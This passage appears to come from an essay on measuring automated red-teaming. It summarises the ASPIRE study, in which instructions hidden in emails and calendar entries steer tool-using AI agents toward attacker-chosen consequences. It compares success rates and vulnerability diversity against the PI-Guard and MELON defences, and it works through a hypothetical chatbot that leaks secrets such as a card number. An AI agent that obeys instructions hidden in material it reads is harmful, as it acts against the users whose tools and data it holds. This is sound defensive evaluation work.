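*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks and outcomes separately for AI agents, which read outside material and act through tools such as email. The attacker hides instructions in that material. Each test specifies the consequence the attacker wants, the injection method (how the hidden text persuades the agent) and the injection source, such as an email or a calendar entry. An attack counts as successful only if fixed rules confirm that the consequence happened and the record of the run links it to the hidden text.

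They count a combination of consequence, method and source as a unique vulnerability if it has at least one success. They also count the consequences, methods and sources separately. For methods and consequences, they report the Gini–Simpson index and normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, so 1 means a perfectly even spread.

| Model used as the attacker | Normalised entropy of methods | Normalised entropy of consequences |
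|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.775 | 0.903 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.765 | 0.874 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.768 | 0.593 |

The four attackers spread their successes over methods almost equally well but differed greatly in the consequences they achieved. This is good evidence that measuring the variety of attacks can't replace measuring the variety of results, though it covers only four attackers and six methods. The attacker also chooses which consequence to aim for, so a narrow range of consequences may partly reflect what it tried rather than what the agent would have done.

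The success rate was an equally poor guide to the variety of failures found. He and colleagues tested one version of ASPIRE that only looked for new vulnerabilities and another that only developed candidates from an initial analysis of the agent. The first succeeded in 40.0 per cent of tests and found 81 unique vulnerabilities. The second succeeded slightly more often, in 45.5 per cent of tests, but found only 24. The full system, which combines the two approaches, succeeded in 52.4 per cent and found 96.

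The two measures can also rank defences differently. ASPIRE's average success rate against a defence called PI-Guard was 42.0 per cent on one benchmark and 29.8 per cent on another, compared with 51.0 and 30.6 per cent against a second defence, MELON. Yet ASPIRE found slightly more unique vulnerabilities against PI-Guard (84) than against MELON (78), even though PI-Guard stopped more attacks.

The 96 unique vulnerabilities involve only 43 different consequences, because a consequence reached by two methods counts twice. That makes sense if each method needs its own repair, but it overstates how many different harms the agent can cause. The separate counts let a reader see both how many vulnerabilities there are to repair and how many harms are possible. The count of injection sources is hard to interpret, however, because the paper gives 40 in one place and a total of 27 in another.

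#### Two hypothetical attackers

Suppose two attackers each make 1,000 attempts on the cinema's chatbot, and a person confirms every success.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 40% | 12% |
| Prompt diversity (mean cosine distance) | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Distinct failures | 4 | 24 |
| Successful prompts per failure | 100 | 5 |
| Grave failures | 1 | 0 |

Attacker A would look better in a report that gave only the first two rows. Attacker B does better on the third row, with six times as many distinct leaks from less than a third as many successes. Someone testing an input filter would still want A's 400 varied prompts. And if one of A's leaks is the customer's card number, the developer should fix that before anything on B's list.

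The average of 100 prompts per failure doesn't show how unevenly A's successes are distributed. Suppose 350 name the butler, 40 reveal the detective's death, 8 reveal who inherits the house and 2 give out the card number. A researcher might draw 120 of A's 400 successes at random to match B's total. That is fair for comparing diversity scores, but the sample would miss the card number about half the time. The list of failures should therefore come from all the successes, with the number of prompts beside each failure.

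The number of prompts per failure also has no ideal value. A high number may mean that the attacker wasted its attempts, or that the chatbot has one weakness that many different wordings can trigger. A low number may mean that the search was efficient or that it is unfinished. If 20 of B's 24 failures appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that its next success reveals a new failure would be 20/120, or about 17 per cent, so B should keep searching.
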